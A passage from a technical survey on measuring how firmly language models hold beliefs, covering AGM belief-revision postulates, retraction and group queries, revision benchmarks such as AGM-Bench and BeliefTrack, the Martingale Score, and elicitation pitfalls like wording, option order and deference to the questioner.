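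Unstated background premises can make a model appear to violate dominance when it does not. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) gives an example in which "Paris is in a European country" implies "France is a European country" only with the help of background knowledge. Similarly, let p be "Mary Shelley was born in August 1797" and q be "Mary Shelley finished *Frankenstein* before she turned twenty". p entails q only together with a premise b, that she finished the book in the spring of 1817. A model that is sure of her birth date but unsure when she finished the book may give up q before p without being inconsistent. Dominance only requires that p ∧ b ≤ q, and by conjunctiveness p ∧ b is level with the less entrenched of p and b, so q may be less entrenched than p whenever b is.

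The fix is to write the missing premise b into the statement and compare "p and b" with q, or to use entailments that hold by form or meaning alone. Ajayi and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check their ladders and discarded 46 of 146. A similar check would help here, though a checker with the same background knowledge may overlook the same premise. The checker should therefore be asked to describe a situation, however strange, in which p is true and q is false.

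### Conjunctions, undecided statements and logical truths

For conjunctiveness, the most useful test items involve two beliefs that the model keeps over a third. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.95 in p, 0.95 in q and 0.92 in r, and that the three are independent. The model will keep p over r and q over r whether it follows confidence or an entrenchment ordering that matches its confidence in these three beliefs. If it has an entrenchment ordering, it must also keep "p and q" over r, because a conjunction is as entrenched as its weaker part. But the conjunction has a probability of only 0.90. If a model that follows confidence learned that r and "p and q" are not both true, it would give r a probability of 0.53 and the conjunction 0.43, and so keep r.

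The direction of a failure suggests its cause. If the model gives up the conjunction to keep a statement, but would give up that statement to keep either part of the conjunction, it is probably following confidence. If it keeps the conjunction over a statement that it would keep over the weaker part, confidence can't explain the choice, because a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. The model may be averaging the two parts.

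Minimality concerns the statements that the screening classed as undecided. An AGM agent that learns that a belief p and an undecided statement u are not both true keeps p, however weak p is, and infers that u is false. Two undecided statements should tie, with the model affirming neither. The most informative test items pair a belief just above the cut-off with an undecided statement just below it. With a cut-off of 0.8, a model might believe p at 0.82 and be undecided about an independent u at 0.78. Learning that p and u are not both true lowers the probability of p to 0.50, which is below the cut-off. A model that follows confidence would then give up p, but minimality requires it to keep p.

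For maximality, the experimenter sets each belief against a logical truth, such as "either it rained in Lisbon on 3 May 1911 or it did not". The model should always keep the logical truth and give up the belief. A model that keeps "copper conducts electricity" even on this supposition may be treating it as unrevisable or may be rejecting the supposition. Maximality is the least realistic of the postulates, so it is better to list such statements separately than to conclude that the model has no ordering.

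### The group query

The group query separates entrenchment from confidence, which simple pairwise choices often can't do, by putting many beliefs at risk at once.

The experimenter chooses ten unrelated beliefs, each with a confidence of 0.9, and tells the model that at least one of them is false. Before the model was told this, the probability that all ten were true was 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the probability that at least one was false was about 0.65. The probability that a given belief was true and at least one of the others was false was 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Once the model learns that at least one is false, the probability of each belief becomes 0.55 / 0.65, or about 0.85. If the model believes any statement with a probability of at least 0.8, it can accept the news and still believe each of the ten.

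An AGM agent can't accept the news and keep all ten beliefs, because together they contradict it. It gives up the least entrenched belief, keeps the other nine, and infers from them and the news that the one it gave up is false. If several beliefs tie for least entrenched, it gives up all of them, so an agent that held all ten equally firmly would end up with no opinion on any of them.

Changing the size of the group makes the difference clearer. For n independent beliefs with confidence c, the probability of each after the news is:

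(c − cⁿ) / (1 − cⁿ)

| Beliefs in the group, each at 0.9 | Probability that all are true, before the news | Probability of each, after the news |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.89 |

With a cut-off of 0.8, a model that follows confidence gives up every belief in a group of five and none in a group of seven. An AGM agent always gives up at least one. The experimenter should therefore present the same statements to the model in groups of different sizes.

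The details need some care:

- As in the pairwise query, all the questions belong in one reply, in an order that changes from run to run. The experimenter should also ask whether all ten are true, because a model that says yes has not accepted the news.
- The beliefs should have nearly equal confidence. If one starts at 0.8 and the rest at 0.9, it falls to 0.71 while the others stay above 0.85. A model that follows confidence would then drop exactly one belief, as an AGM agent might.
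- The model may answer "impossible to tell" ten times just because nobody has told it which statement is false. To interpret this, the experimenter has to know how it labels ordinary statements that it gives a probability of 0.85. If it calls those true but gives up the ten, a fixed cut-off does not explain its answers.

### Whether keeping all ten is irrational

The group query is a practical version of two paradoxes. In the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961, someone believes of each ticket in a large, fair lottery that it will lose, but also believes that one ticket will win. David Makinson, later one of the three founders of AGM, devised the preface paradox, in which an author believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that it must contain a mistake. The preface paradox is closer to the group query because the author has separate evidence for each claim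 and may hold some more firmly than others, whereas the lottery gives no reason to single out any ticket.

Both paradoxes arise because several statements can each be above the threshold for belief while their conjunction is below it. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, work out when an agent's beliefs do include all their conjunctions. The agent must believe some statement for which each possible world where it is true is more probable than all the worlds where it is false combined. This is also the condition for a stable proposition in Leitgeb's theory when the threshold is one half. For ten independent beliefs at 0.9, the world in which all are true has a probability of 0.35 and the other worlds together have 0.65, so the conjunction of all ten does not meet the condition. Apart from logical truths, the only statement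 about the ten that does is that at least one of them is true, so an agent that insisted on believing the conjunctions of its beliefs would believe almost nothing about them.

The case for keeping all ten is that each is still probably true. The agent can expect 8.5 of them to be true, and dropping one without specific evidence against it would most likely mean dropping a true one. Kyburg therefore rejected the rule that someone who believes several statements must also believe their conjunction.

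The objection is that people use beliefs together as premises. An engineer who relies on ten assumptions for one calculation needs all of them to be true, so if she knows that one is false, she shouldn't trust the result. In classical logic, the ten beliefs combined with the news also imply every statement. Kyburg's defenders can reply that she should work out the probability that all ten are true before relying on them together, and that this probability was only 0.35 even before the news, which was already a reason for caution.

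An experimenter does not have to settle this dispute. A model that keeps all ten may be rational, but an entrenchment ordering over a logically closed belief set does not describe its behavior. For such a model, probabilities and conditional probabilities describe its beliefs better.

### How people compare

People don't satisfy all of the postulates either. In *Belief revision and uncertain reasoning*, Politzer and Carles (2001) tested which beliefs people abandon, using a task much like the retraction query. Participants read two statements by different speakers, such as "if P then Q" and "P", followed by the conclusion Q and an indisputable fact that contradicted it. They had to say which statement they would now doubt or deny.

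In the first experiment, 80 business students answered four such problems about an imaginary planet. They revised the compound statement 53 per cent of the time, the simple one 25 per cent and both 17 per cent. They revised the compound statement more often whether it was a conditional, "P or Q" or "not both P and Q", and Politzer and Carles suggest that this is because a statement with two parts has more chances of error. Participants also preferred doubting a statement to denying it, by 78 per cent to 17.

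The second experiment varied how plausible the conditional was. Its 36 participants revised implausible conditionals 91 per cent of the time and plausible ones 44 per cent. Politzer and Carles conclude that entrenchment depends mainly on content and that formal properties alone explain little. This counts against the view that logical form determines what people give up, but it does not refute the postulates, which only rule out certain combinations of choices and let the agent rank unrelated beliefs. The result also does not show whether people followed entrenchment or confidence, because they are more confident in plausible conditionals.

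The first experiment is a reason to use statements of the same form when testing models. If a model gives up a conditional and keeps a simple fact, the conditional's complexity may be the cause.

Go and Anderson's participants tended to average their disbelief in the two parts of a disjunction instead of taking the lower rank. Confidence does not explain this. A disjunction is at least as probable as either part, so it deserves no more disbelief than the less disbelieved part. People who followed probability would therefore have erred in the opposite direction, below the lower rank.

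Averaging does not describe all their results. When the question was about September temperatures in Boston, the median disbelief was 6 for a high between −9 and 0°C, 2 for one between 1 and 10°C, and 2 for a high in either range, exactly as the theory requires. In the third experiment, Go and Anderson chose parts that differed more in plausibility. The lower rank then predicted the rank of the disjunction better than the higher one did, though only 31 per cent of answers matched it exactly. In that experiment's lottery task, participants held 900 of the 1,000 tickets, and many broke the law of negation by disbelieving both that they would win and that they would lose. A model might likewise pass a test on one subject and fail it on another, so each postulate needs test items from several subjects.

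### Telling noise from real inconsistency

A model with a definite ordering will still produce a few violations if its answers are somewhat random. Real inconsistencies recur in the same triple and the same direction when the experimenter repeats the questions. If each pair is run 20 times and a comparison is decided only when at least 15 runs agree, random variation seldom produces a cycle of three decided comparisons. Cycles made of closer results, such as three 11-to-9 splits, can be ignored. A model that was indifferent between three statements would produce a decided cycle in about 2 of every 100,000 triples, so even one in a table of 120 triples is worth investigating.

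For weaker patterns, the experimenter can fit a Bradley–Terry model, use it to simulate a thousand tables of the same size, and count the violations in each. If the real table has more violations than 95 per cent of the simulated ones, noise around a single scale is an unlikely explanation. Noise mostly reverses statements that are close together in the ranking, so it is less likely to explain cycles that join the top of the list to the bottom.

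Pokharel and colleagues looked for a related sign that the models' errors were more than noise. In their simulations with evenly spaced scores, the share of cyclic triples fell as the list grew, whereas with real models it stayed roughly constant. But they varied the length of the real lists by drawing random subsets of the same cases. A random subset has, on average, the same share of cyclic triples as the full list, so the share would have stayed roughly constant even if the errors were only noise.

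Shuffling a model's actual answers is sometimes a better baseline than coin tosses, because it preserves how often the model says "impossible to tell". A model that says this in most runs will have few cycles simply because it makes few choices. Go and Anderson shuffled answers in their sixth experiment, which asked people about an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that were black or yellow in unknown proportion. Ranking theory forbids disbelieving "red" less than "black" but "black or yellow" less than "red or yellow". This pattern appeared in 8.6 per cent of participants' ranks, compared with an average of 21 per cent when the researchers shuffled the ranks for each statement among the participants, so people were more consistent than chance. When the same people placed bets instead, 49 per cent showed the corresponding pattern in the first round. A violation may therefore come from how the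 question is asked rather than from the beliefs.

Repeating an identical prompt can't reveal this kind of error, because the same wording may produce the same mistake every time. Wu and colleagues put an irrelevant sentence, such as one about tourists visiting a castle, before a question and compared 30 answers with the added sentence to 30 without it. They found that answers which shifted less were more likely to be correct. An experimenter can also add irrelevant sentences when testing a cyclic triple, and count it as a real inconsistency only if it persists across several of them.

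Even perfectly consistent answers need checking, because they can result from the order in which the statements are presented. Suppose a model always keeps whichever statement comes first, and the experimenter lists every pair in alphabetical order. The results will contain no cycles and agree completely between runs, but the ranking will simply be alphabetical. If the experimenter reverses each pair in half the runs, the model will keep each statement half the time, and the apparent ordering will disappear.

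## Testing whether the model revises its beliefs coherently

An ordering inferred from retraction queries is valid only if the model revises its beliefs as the theory assumes. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2026) restates the representation theorem for revision. The theorem implies that if a model systematically breaks any of the eight postulates, it has no single ordering to infer.

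*When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013) calls the six basic postulates "much too permissive" on their own. A model whose choices form a cycle can still satisfy all six by accepting each piece of news and ending with consistent beliefs. The cycle must break one of the other two postulates, which compare an agent's responses to different pieces of news. Passing the basic tests is therefore necessary but not sufficient for having an ordering.

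### The postulates as test items

Suppose a model reads that Anna is at the library, that her bicycle is outside the library if she is there, and that the café closes at six. The experimenter then gives the model one piece of news in a fresh copy of the conversation. K is the model's belief set before the news.

| Postulate | In symbols | News | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | "Anna is not at the library" | It says that she is not there |
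| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | "Her bicycle is not outside the library" | It gives up either Anna's being there or the rule about the bicycle |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | "Ben is at the library" | It does not add that Anna and Ben came together |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K + p ⊆ K ∗ p | "Ben is at the library" | It still says that Anna is there, and so that both are |
| Extensionality | If p and q are equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | "Anna and Ben are not both there" or, in another copy, "Anna is not there or Ben is not there" | It has the same beliefs after either wording |
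| Preservation, as AGM-Bench uses the word | None of the eight | "Anna is not at the library" | It still says that the café closes at six |

The sixth basic postulate, closure, requires the revised beliefs to include their own consequences. The remaining two are:

- Disjunctive overlap: whatever the agent would believe after learning p, and also after learning q, it believes after learning "p or q".
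- Subexpansion: if learning q leaves p open, then learning "p and q" costs the agent nothing that it would have believed after learning q alone.

Inclusion and vacuity constrain the agent only when the new information is compatible with what it believes. If K contains ¬p, then K + p contains every sentence, so no revision could add a sentence outside it. An experiment that only contradicts the model's beliefs therefore tests neither postulate.

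*Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) uses "preservation" as another name for vacuity, but AGM-Bench lists the two separately and uses "preservation" to mean that unrelated beliefs stay the same. No AGM postulate requires this when the news contradicts what the agent believes. For example, an agent might treat all worlds inconsistent with its beliefs as equally implausible. When it learns that Anna is not at the library, it also loses its belief about the café, and keeps only the news and what follows from it. This agent satisfies all eight postulates and has an entrenchment ordering, in which all its beliefs except logical truths are tied. If a model fails to preserve unrelated beliefs, its ordering may therefore be nearly flat, whereas failures of inclusion suggest that it has no ordering.

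### What AGM-Bench found

*AGM-Bench* (2026) is the first benchmark designed around these postulates. It tests seven language models on 2,400 synthetic scenarios of controlled logical complexity. According to its abstract, all seven satisfied success and consistency at high rates but systematically violated inclusion and preservation. The abstract gives no figures for these results, so it does not show how large the violations were or how much the models differed. It names only two of the models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025.

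High rates of satisfying the success postulate are not surprising, since a model can pass by repeating what it has just read. Violations of inclusion would matter more for measuring entrenchment, but they may not be real violations. A synthetic test treats the scenario's premises as the whole belief set, while the model also has background beliefs about libraries, cafés and people. If it infers that Anna and Ben are both reading, this may follow from the premises combined with those background beliefs, though not from the premises alone. Replacing familiar words with made-up ones would reduce this problem.

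Some failures of preservation may also be reasonable. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, points out that AGM leaves out whatever becomes true through the revision itself. For example, once the model has learned that Anna is not at the library, the passage it read has also turned out to contain an error. A careful reader might then trust the rest of the passage less, including what it said about the café. The experimenter can rule out this explanation by attributing each premise to a different source.

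Camargo also notes that AGM describes how rational agents revise their beliefs, so real agents that break its postulates do not refute it as a standard, even if no entrenchment ordering describes those agents.

### Benchmarks that change the evidence

Other benchmarks check whether a model reaches the right conclusion after its evidence changes. In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) introduced an early one, Belief-R, because most evaluations had given models only consistent information. Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona extended the idea in *ReviseQA* to logic problems that add or withdraw information over several turns.

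*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) asks a model a question, changes a single premise, and asks the question again. Qwen3 1.7B answered 67 per cent of the questions correctly before the change and 47 per cent after it. It was always right when the change added support for the conclusion, and always wrong when the change removed support or added a fact that defeated it. Removing support is the closest of these tests to contraction, because the right answer becomes "uncertain". The smaller Qwen3 0.6B got these questions right, but only because it answered "uncertain" to every revised question. Phi-4-mini did best, with 85 per cent correct after the change. The evidence is thin because each model was tested on only 20 or 30 problems, divided among four types of change.

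BeliefTrack is larger and allows an exact check at every turn. In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the Neighbor-Consistency Belief score, give the model a finite list of hypotheses and ask which ones the evidence still allows. In one task, the hypotheses are faults in a circuit. A current in the main line rules out a dead battery and an open switch, which leaves four possible faults in two resistors. If no current flows through the first resistor, either it is broken or the second has short-circuited. If there is also a voltage across the first, it must be broken. The other task works the same way with rules about triples of numbers.

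The benchmark counts three kinds of error. In a failed stay, new evidence only repeats what the model already knew, but the model answers incorrectly. In a failed update, a correction replaces an earlier piece of evidence, but the model does not reach the new answer. In a failed isolation, the model answers correctly until the experimenter adds irrelevant text, such as an appeal to authority. The table gives the percentage of items failed.

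| Model | Rules: stay | Rules: update | Rules: isolation | Circuits: stay | Circuits: update | Circuits: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99 | 98 | 97 | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47 | 60 | 84 | 43 | 63 | 95 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, told how to track evidence | 49 | 69 | 81 | 47 | 64 | 81 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, trained on the rules task | 6 | 8 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 35 |

These rates are higher than the failure rates for single runs, because an item counts as failed if any of three runs fails. If the runs were independent and all items equally hard, a rate of 47 per cent would mean that about 19 per cent of single runs failed. A stay can also count as failed even if the model was wrong beforehand, so a model that can't work out the circuit at all will fail almost every item without having dropped any belief. Larger models made fewer errors in a pilot study of 135 rule items with irrelevant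 text, where GPT-5.2 failed 20 per cent, DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 32 per cent and Qwen3.5-Plus failed 47 per cent.

Corrections are hard because they can restore a hypothesis that the model had ruled out. The model has to keep track of which evidence ruled it out. Doyle's truth maintenance systems did this by recording the reasons for beliefs. When Xu and colleagues asked models to rank all the hypotheses, a restored hypothesis often stayed low in the ranking. In other cases, the model ranked the right hypothesis first but left it out of its answer, so its ranking and its answer indicated different beliefs.

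BeliefTrack and DeltaLogic supply the relevant evidence in the prompt. Failures show that a model tracks that evidence badly, which may be separate from whether its beliefs about Canberra or copper have a stable ordering. The trained model's results support this distinction. Training on number rules also reduced its errors on circuits, so it seems to have learned something general about following evidence.

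### Why a second query measures a different state

AGM does not supply a new ordering after a change, so in 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed revising an agent's whole state E, which includes its belief set B(E) and its ordering. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (Booth and Meyer, 2011) states Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates for an agent that learns p and then q.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
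|---|---|---|
| C1 | If q ⊢ p, then B(E ∗ p ∗ q) = B(E ∗ q) | More specific news makes earlier, vaguer news redundant |
| C2 | If q ⊢ ¬p, then B(E ∗ p ∗ q) = B(E ∗ q) | If the later news contradicts the earlier, only the later counts |
| C3 | If p ∈ B(E ∗ q), then p ∈ B(E ∗ p ∗ q) | If q alone would make the agent believe p, it also does so after p |
| C4 | If ¬p ∉ B(E ∗ q), then ¬p ∉ B(E ∗ p ∗ q) | If q alone would not make the agent reject p, it does not do so after p |

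To test one of these, the experimenter compares a conversation containing both pieces of news with one containing only the second. For C2, one copy of the model might read "Ben is at home" followed by "Ben is not at home", while the other reads only "Ben is not at home". Both copies should end with the same beliefs. But a source that contradicts itself may deserve less trust, so the two statements should again come from different sources.

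In terms of possible worlds, learning p doesn't change the plausibility order among the worlds where p is true (p-worlds) or among the worlds where p is false. It can only raise p-worlds relative to the others. Many rules satisfy these conditions, and Booth and Meyer describe the two extremes. Natural revision moves only the most plausible p-worlds to the top of the order, while lexicographic revision moves all p-worlds above all the others.

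The agent in the four-world example, who reacts as Abe did, shows how much the choice of rule matters. An experimenter tells the agent that p and q are not both true, as in a retraction query.

| World | Rank at the start | After natural revision | After lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Only p true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only q true | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither true | 3 | 3 | 2 |

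Under either rule, the agent keeps p and rejects q. The experimenter then says that q is true. After natural revision, the agent believes both p and q, as if it had never heard the first piece of news. After lexicographic revision, it still accepts that p and q are not both true, so it gives up p. A second query in the same conversation therefore gives opposite results for p under the two rules, even though the agent started with the same ordering.

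Booth and Meyer reject natural revision because it can ignore the earlier news completely. They propose restrained revision, which changes as little as possible while giving the earlier news some weight. But it differs from natural revision only where the old ordering had ties, so in this example it gives the same result.

Withdrawing the supposition can restore the agent's original beliefs without restoring their order of entrenchment. Suppose the agent also believes r, more firmly than p or q, and the experimenter now says that p and q are both true after all. By C2, the agent returns to its original beliefs. But under lexicographic revision, every world in which p and q are both true is now more plausible than any world in which either is false, so p and q have become more entrenched than r. This is another reason to run each retraction query in a fresh context.

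*AGM-Bench* also tested the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Over repeated revisions, the models often kept information that the scenario had retracted and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Models trained to reason did better than standard chat models on a single revision but deteriorated faster over several. Similarly, models in BeliefTrack failed more often as the gap between a piece of evidence and its correction grew. One possible reason is that a retracted statement remains in the model's context, so the model has to keep discounting it.

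### Updates that drift towards the existing opinion

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses "belief entrenchment" in another sense, for a tendency to update in favour of what one already thinks. Its measure is based on the martingale property of rational probabilities, meaning that an agent cannot expect its own probability to move in a particular direction. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should already be more confident today.

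To compute the score, He and colleagues collect a model's probabilities before and after it reasons about many questions, and fit a straight line:

change in probability = M × (starting probability) + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and a rational agent should have a slope of zero on average. If M is 0.1 and the model starts at 0.8 on one question and 0.3 on another, its expected change is 0.05 higher on the first question than on the second. A positive slope means that reasoning tends to widen the gaps between the model's initial opinions.

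The score describes a whole set of updates, so it can't show that one belief is more entrenched than another. An agent with a good entrenchment ordering could have any score. A score of zero doesn't prove that a model updates well, since a model that never revised its beliefs would also get zero.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, on opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a paper. Another model read the reasoning and estimated the probability expressed at each step. When the models reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and system prompt. M averaged 0.10 for the Reddit opinions, 0.09 for the papers and 0.04 for the forecasts. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, none of the 18 M scores differed clearly from zero. Forecasts tended to be less accurate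 when the absolute value of M was higher.

Oddly, all three exceptions occurred when the system prompt told the model to stick to its initial view. Across all subjects, the average score was 0.082 with this prompt and 0.072 with one that encouraged critical thinking, a difference well within the margin of error. The score may therefore reflect something besides stubbornness. A model might begin its reasoning cautiously and state its full confidence only at the end, which would produce a positive slope even if its opinion had not changed.

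### Over-reaction to new data

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite tendency. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose batches of simulated experiments on problems such as optimising a protein, and gave them the results of each batch before they chose the next. They estimated the models' beliefs about which options were best from their reasoning and, separately, from the experiments they chose. The two estimates agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76.

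The corrected Martingale Scores were negative at every step, meaning the models gave up too much of their earlier opinion. A second measure, which subtracts the fall in uncertainty from the movement in belief, also indicated overreaction. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones.

The correction is for measurement error. If a starting probability reads too high by chance, the next reading will usually be lower, and the model will seem to have lowered its estimate. Suppose the true starting probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the readings have an independent error of 0.1. A perfectly rational agent would get a score of −0.01 / (0.04 + 0.01), or −0.2. Akke and colleagues therefore had to remove this bias before concluding that the models over-reacted. This bias cannot explain the positive scores that He and colleagues reported, because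 independent errors would have lowered them.

The two results are compatible, because He and colleagues studied models reasoning without new evidence, while Akke and colleagues supplied new data at each step. A model could drift towards its first opinion without new evidence and still overreact when it receives some. The strength of the initial opinion seems to matter less, because the models also overreacted when Akke and colleagues replaced the chemical names with meaningless labels. But the studies also differ in their models, tasks and definitions of belief, and neither ran both conditions on the same model. Asking one model for the same forecasts with and without incoming news would test whether new evidence explains the difference.

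Anyone measuring firmness should hold constant how long the model reasons before each question and what data it sees. Otherwise, two beliefs may appear to differ in firmness only because the model reasoned longer about one of them.

### When a model refuses a false premise

If a user says that Canberra is not the capital of Australia and the model disagrees, the model violates the success postulate, even though most people would want it to disagree. The conflict arises because belief revision assumes that the new information is correct beyond any doubt, as *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021) explains, and a user's claim rarely is.

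Credibility-limited revision drops this assumption. The agent revises as usual if the news is in its set of credible statements, and otherwise keeps all its beliefs. In the four-world example, the agent might accept only news that is true in some world of rank 2 or lower. It could then learn that p is false, but it would reject the claim that p and q are both false, which is true only at rank 3.

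A retraction query can't rank two beliefs that are false only in worlds beyond this limit, because the agent rejects the news that at least one of them is false.

The theory usually requires everything that follows from a credible statement to be credible too. Booth and Varzinczak argue against this with an example. Somebody hears that their five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles, and sets the claim aside. They accept it after learning that the King visited a local school that day. "He had lunch with the King, who was visiting his school" is credible, although it entails a claim that was not credible alone. Models may likewise reject a bare correction but accept it with an explanation.

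*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies a graded version of the idea to models that use external tools. In this version, a model should give up a strong belief only if the tool offers stronger expected support. Kumaran and colleagues' ideal reasoner treats its adviser in much the same way.

Refusing a false premise can therefore be rational, but that doesn't excuse every violation of the success postulate. A model that rejects only claims it finds not credible enough should leave its other beliefs unchanged when it refuses, and should accept the same claim from a source that is reliable enough. If it says it accepts the claim but keeps reasoning from the old belief, credibility limits don't explain its behaviour. The experimenter can test success with claims about invented people and places, which the model has no reason to doubt, and report refusals of real-world falsehoods separately.

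## Where elicitation is unreliable and how to detect it

A model's answers can agree with each other and still depend more on the elicitation method than on its beliefs. Such errors can enter at every stage of measurement, from wording the query to repeating runs.

### Wording

Language models respond to wording that indicates how seriously to take a claim. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) paired 3,462 facts with false alternatives and expressed each falsehood in 19 ways. For example, "The capital of France is London" became an instruction to remember it, a report of what somebody's brother believes, or a remark to a small child. They then asked whether Paris was the capital and whether London was. A model counted as following the falsehood only if it answered "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. Asking both questions offsets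 a tendency to prefer "yes" or "no". The analysis included only facts for which the model had answered both questions correctly beforehand.

Across 16 models, child-directed speech, commands, formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals were more effective at getting models to follow falsehoods than chance would explain. Counterfactuals, reports of other people's beliefs, hedged claims and rhetorical questions were less effective. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed falsehoods less often than smaller ones. But in several families the differences between wordings grew with size, so a larger model may resist falsehoods more on average and still be more sensitive to wording. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and have at most 30 billion parameters.

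Some of these differences reflect how the model understood the prompt rather than whether it was persuaded. "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" does not claim that London is the capital of France, so a model that still answers "Paris" has not resisted persuasion. A model that answers "London" after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may only be answering under that supposition.

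If the wording of a retraction query makes the model accept the news more readily for every pair, it changes the number of usable runs but need not change the ordering. The ordering becomes less reliable when the wording favours some statements over others. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that, in comparisons between items, harmless changes to the prompt strengthened or weakened particular biases, including biases towards whole categories of items. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes maths problems in which the word "more" or "less" in the question pulled answers towards that word. Asking which of two beliefs a model holds more firmly may therefore not give the opposite answer to asking which it holds less firmly.

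A wording effect shows up as a preference that repeats under one phrasing and disappears under another. To check for one, the experimenter can write at least three versions of the news before collecting any data and run every pair under each version. If a pair's result changes between versions, that pair is unresolved. Fixing the versions in advance prevents the experimenter from trying several and keeping only the one with the tidiest ordering, which would hide the problem.

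### Order of presentation

A model may favour a statement because of its place in the prompt. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) separates this effect from random variation when a model called JEV chooses between two items. When the experimenters repeated 493 identical requests, the same item won 98.6 per cent of the time. When they swapped the two items, the winner changed in 8.8 per cent of pairs in one study and 8.5 per cent in another. Repeating the prompt in the same order would have missed most of these reversals.

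The reversals had little effect on the overall scale, since scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.98. One likely reason is that position matters most when two options are close, as the review of reward modelling reports. *Maya a1* (2026) fits this explanation. It rotated the answer options on classification tasks that were easy for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, and the model's answer changed on at most 2.4 per cent of items in any task. Order effects are therefore most likely to distort comparisons between beliefs of similar firmness, which are also the ones an experimenter most needs help with.

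A correction for option-order bias from one experiment may not suit another. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5 mini favoured the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its answer freely, but the last option by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. The other models showed few such effects.

Presenting every pair in both orders equally often prevents position bias from favouring one option, but individual answers can still be wrong because of it. *CCD-Bench* (2025) rotated ten options through ten positions for 17 models and found negligible position effects overall. Yet when models chose the option representing Confucian Asia, it was in first place 15.6 per cent of the time, rather than the 10 per cent expected without position bias.

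An experimenter can also estimate the bias by adding a term b to the Bradley–Terry model:

log odds that the first-listed statement i outlasts j = s(i) − s(j) + b

*DIAL* (2026) gives the condition under which the data can separate the position bias b from the scores. The two can't be separated if some set of scores would give the first-listed statement the same lead in every comparison. Suppose copper is listed before Waterloo and Waterloo before the Danube, and the first-listed statement leads by one point each time. The scores may fall by one point at each step, or the model may prefer whatever comes first. A third comparison, with copper listed before the Danube, would help, because score differences alone predict a lead of two points and position alone predicts a lead of one. This assumes that leads add up, which is not always true of a model's choices. Repeating a comparison with the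 two statements swapped tests for position bias without that assumption.

### Suppositions that the model refuses or treats as fiction

A model may fact-check a supposition instead of reasoning from it. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) observed this in a simpler task, in which a user states a belief and the model has to confirm that the user holds it. Whether the belief is true should not affect the answer, but across ten open-weight models, accuracy on false claims was 50 points lower than on true ones when the user said "I vaguely remember", and 14 points higher when the user said "I seriously doubt". Many of the models' reasoning traces contained explicit fact-checking, and an instruction not to fact-check narrowed the gap and raised accuracy.

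A model refuses a retraction query by keeping both statements, often explaining that both are correct. Adding "do not assess whether this supposition is true" may reduce these refusals, but it might also change which statement the model keeps. The experimenter should therefore compare the number of refusals for each pair with and without the instruction.

When a model treats the question as fiction, the problem is harder to detect because the answers still have the right form. The model accepts that one statement is false but chooses which to give up as if it were writing a story, for instance because the world would be more interesting without it. Control pairs can reveal this. If one statement is that 2 + 2 = 4 and the other is a belief just above the screening cut-off, a model that reasons from its own beliefs should nearly always keep the arithmetic. Frequent exceptions suggest that it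 is treating the question as fiction.

Some experimenters describe their material as fictional to avoid refusals. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested medical judgement using patient records it called "fictional health profiles", in a task it called a "research thought experiment". The paper reports that models often refused to state a probability of diabetes, probably because of safety training. The framing gets models to answer, but their answers may then be about the fiction rather than what they believe about real patients. Repeating part of the test without the framing, on a model that will answer either way, would show how much the framing changes the answers.

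### Compliance with the questioner

A question can suggest which answer the questioner wants. "Do you still believe that the Danube flows into the Black Sea?" suggests that the model should stop believing it, so a model that defers to users will give up whichever statement the experimenter asks about this way.

Pal and colleagues varied the objection in a challenge test to measure how much such hints matter. The table shows the percentage of correct answers each model kept, averaged over four question sets.

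| Challenge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to reconsider | 45 | 78 | 51 |
| Asks whether it is sure | 42 | 71 | 73 |
| Asks it to revisit its solution | 46 | 78 | 58 |
| Expresses doubt about the answer | 41 | 62 | 55 |
| States that the answer is incorrect | 42 | 57 | 43 |

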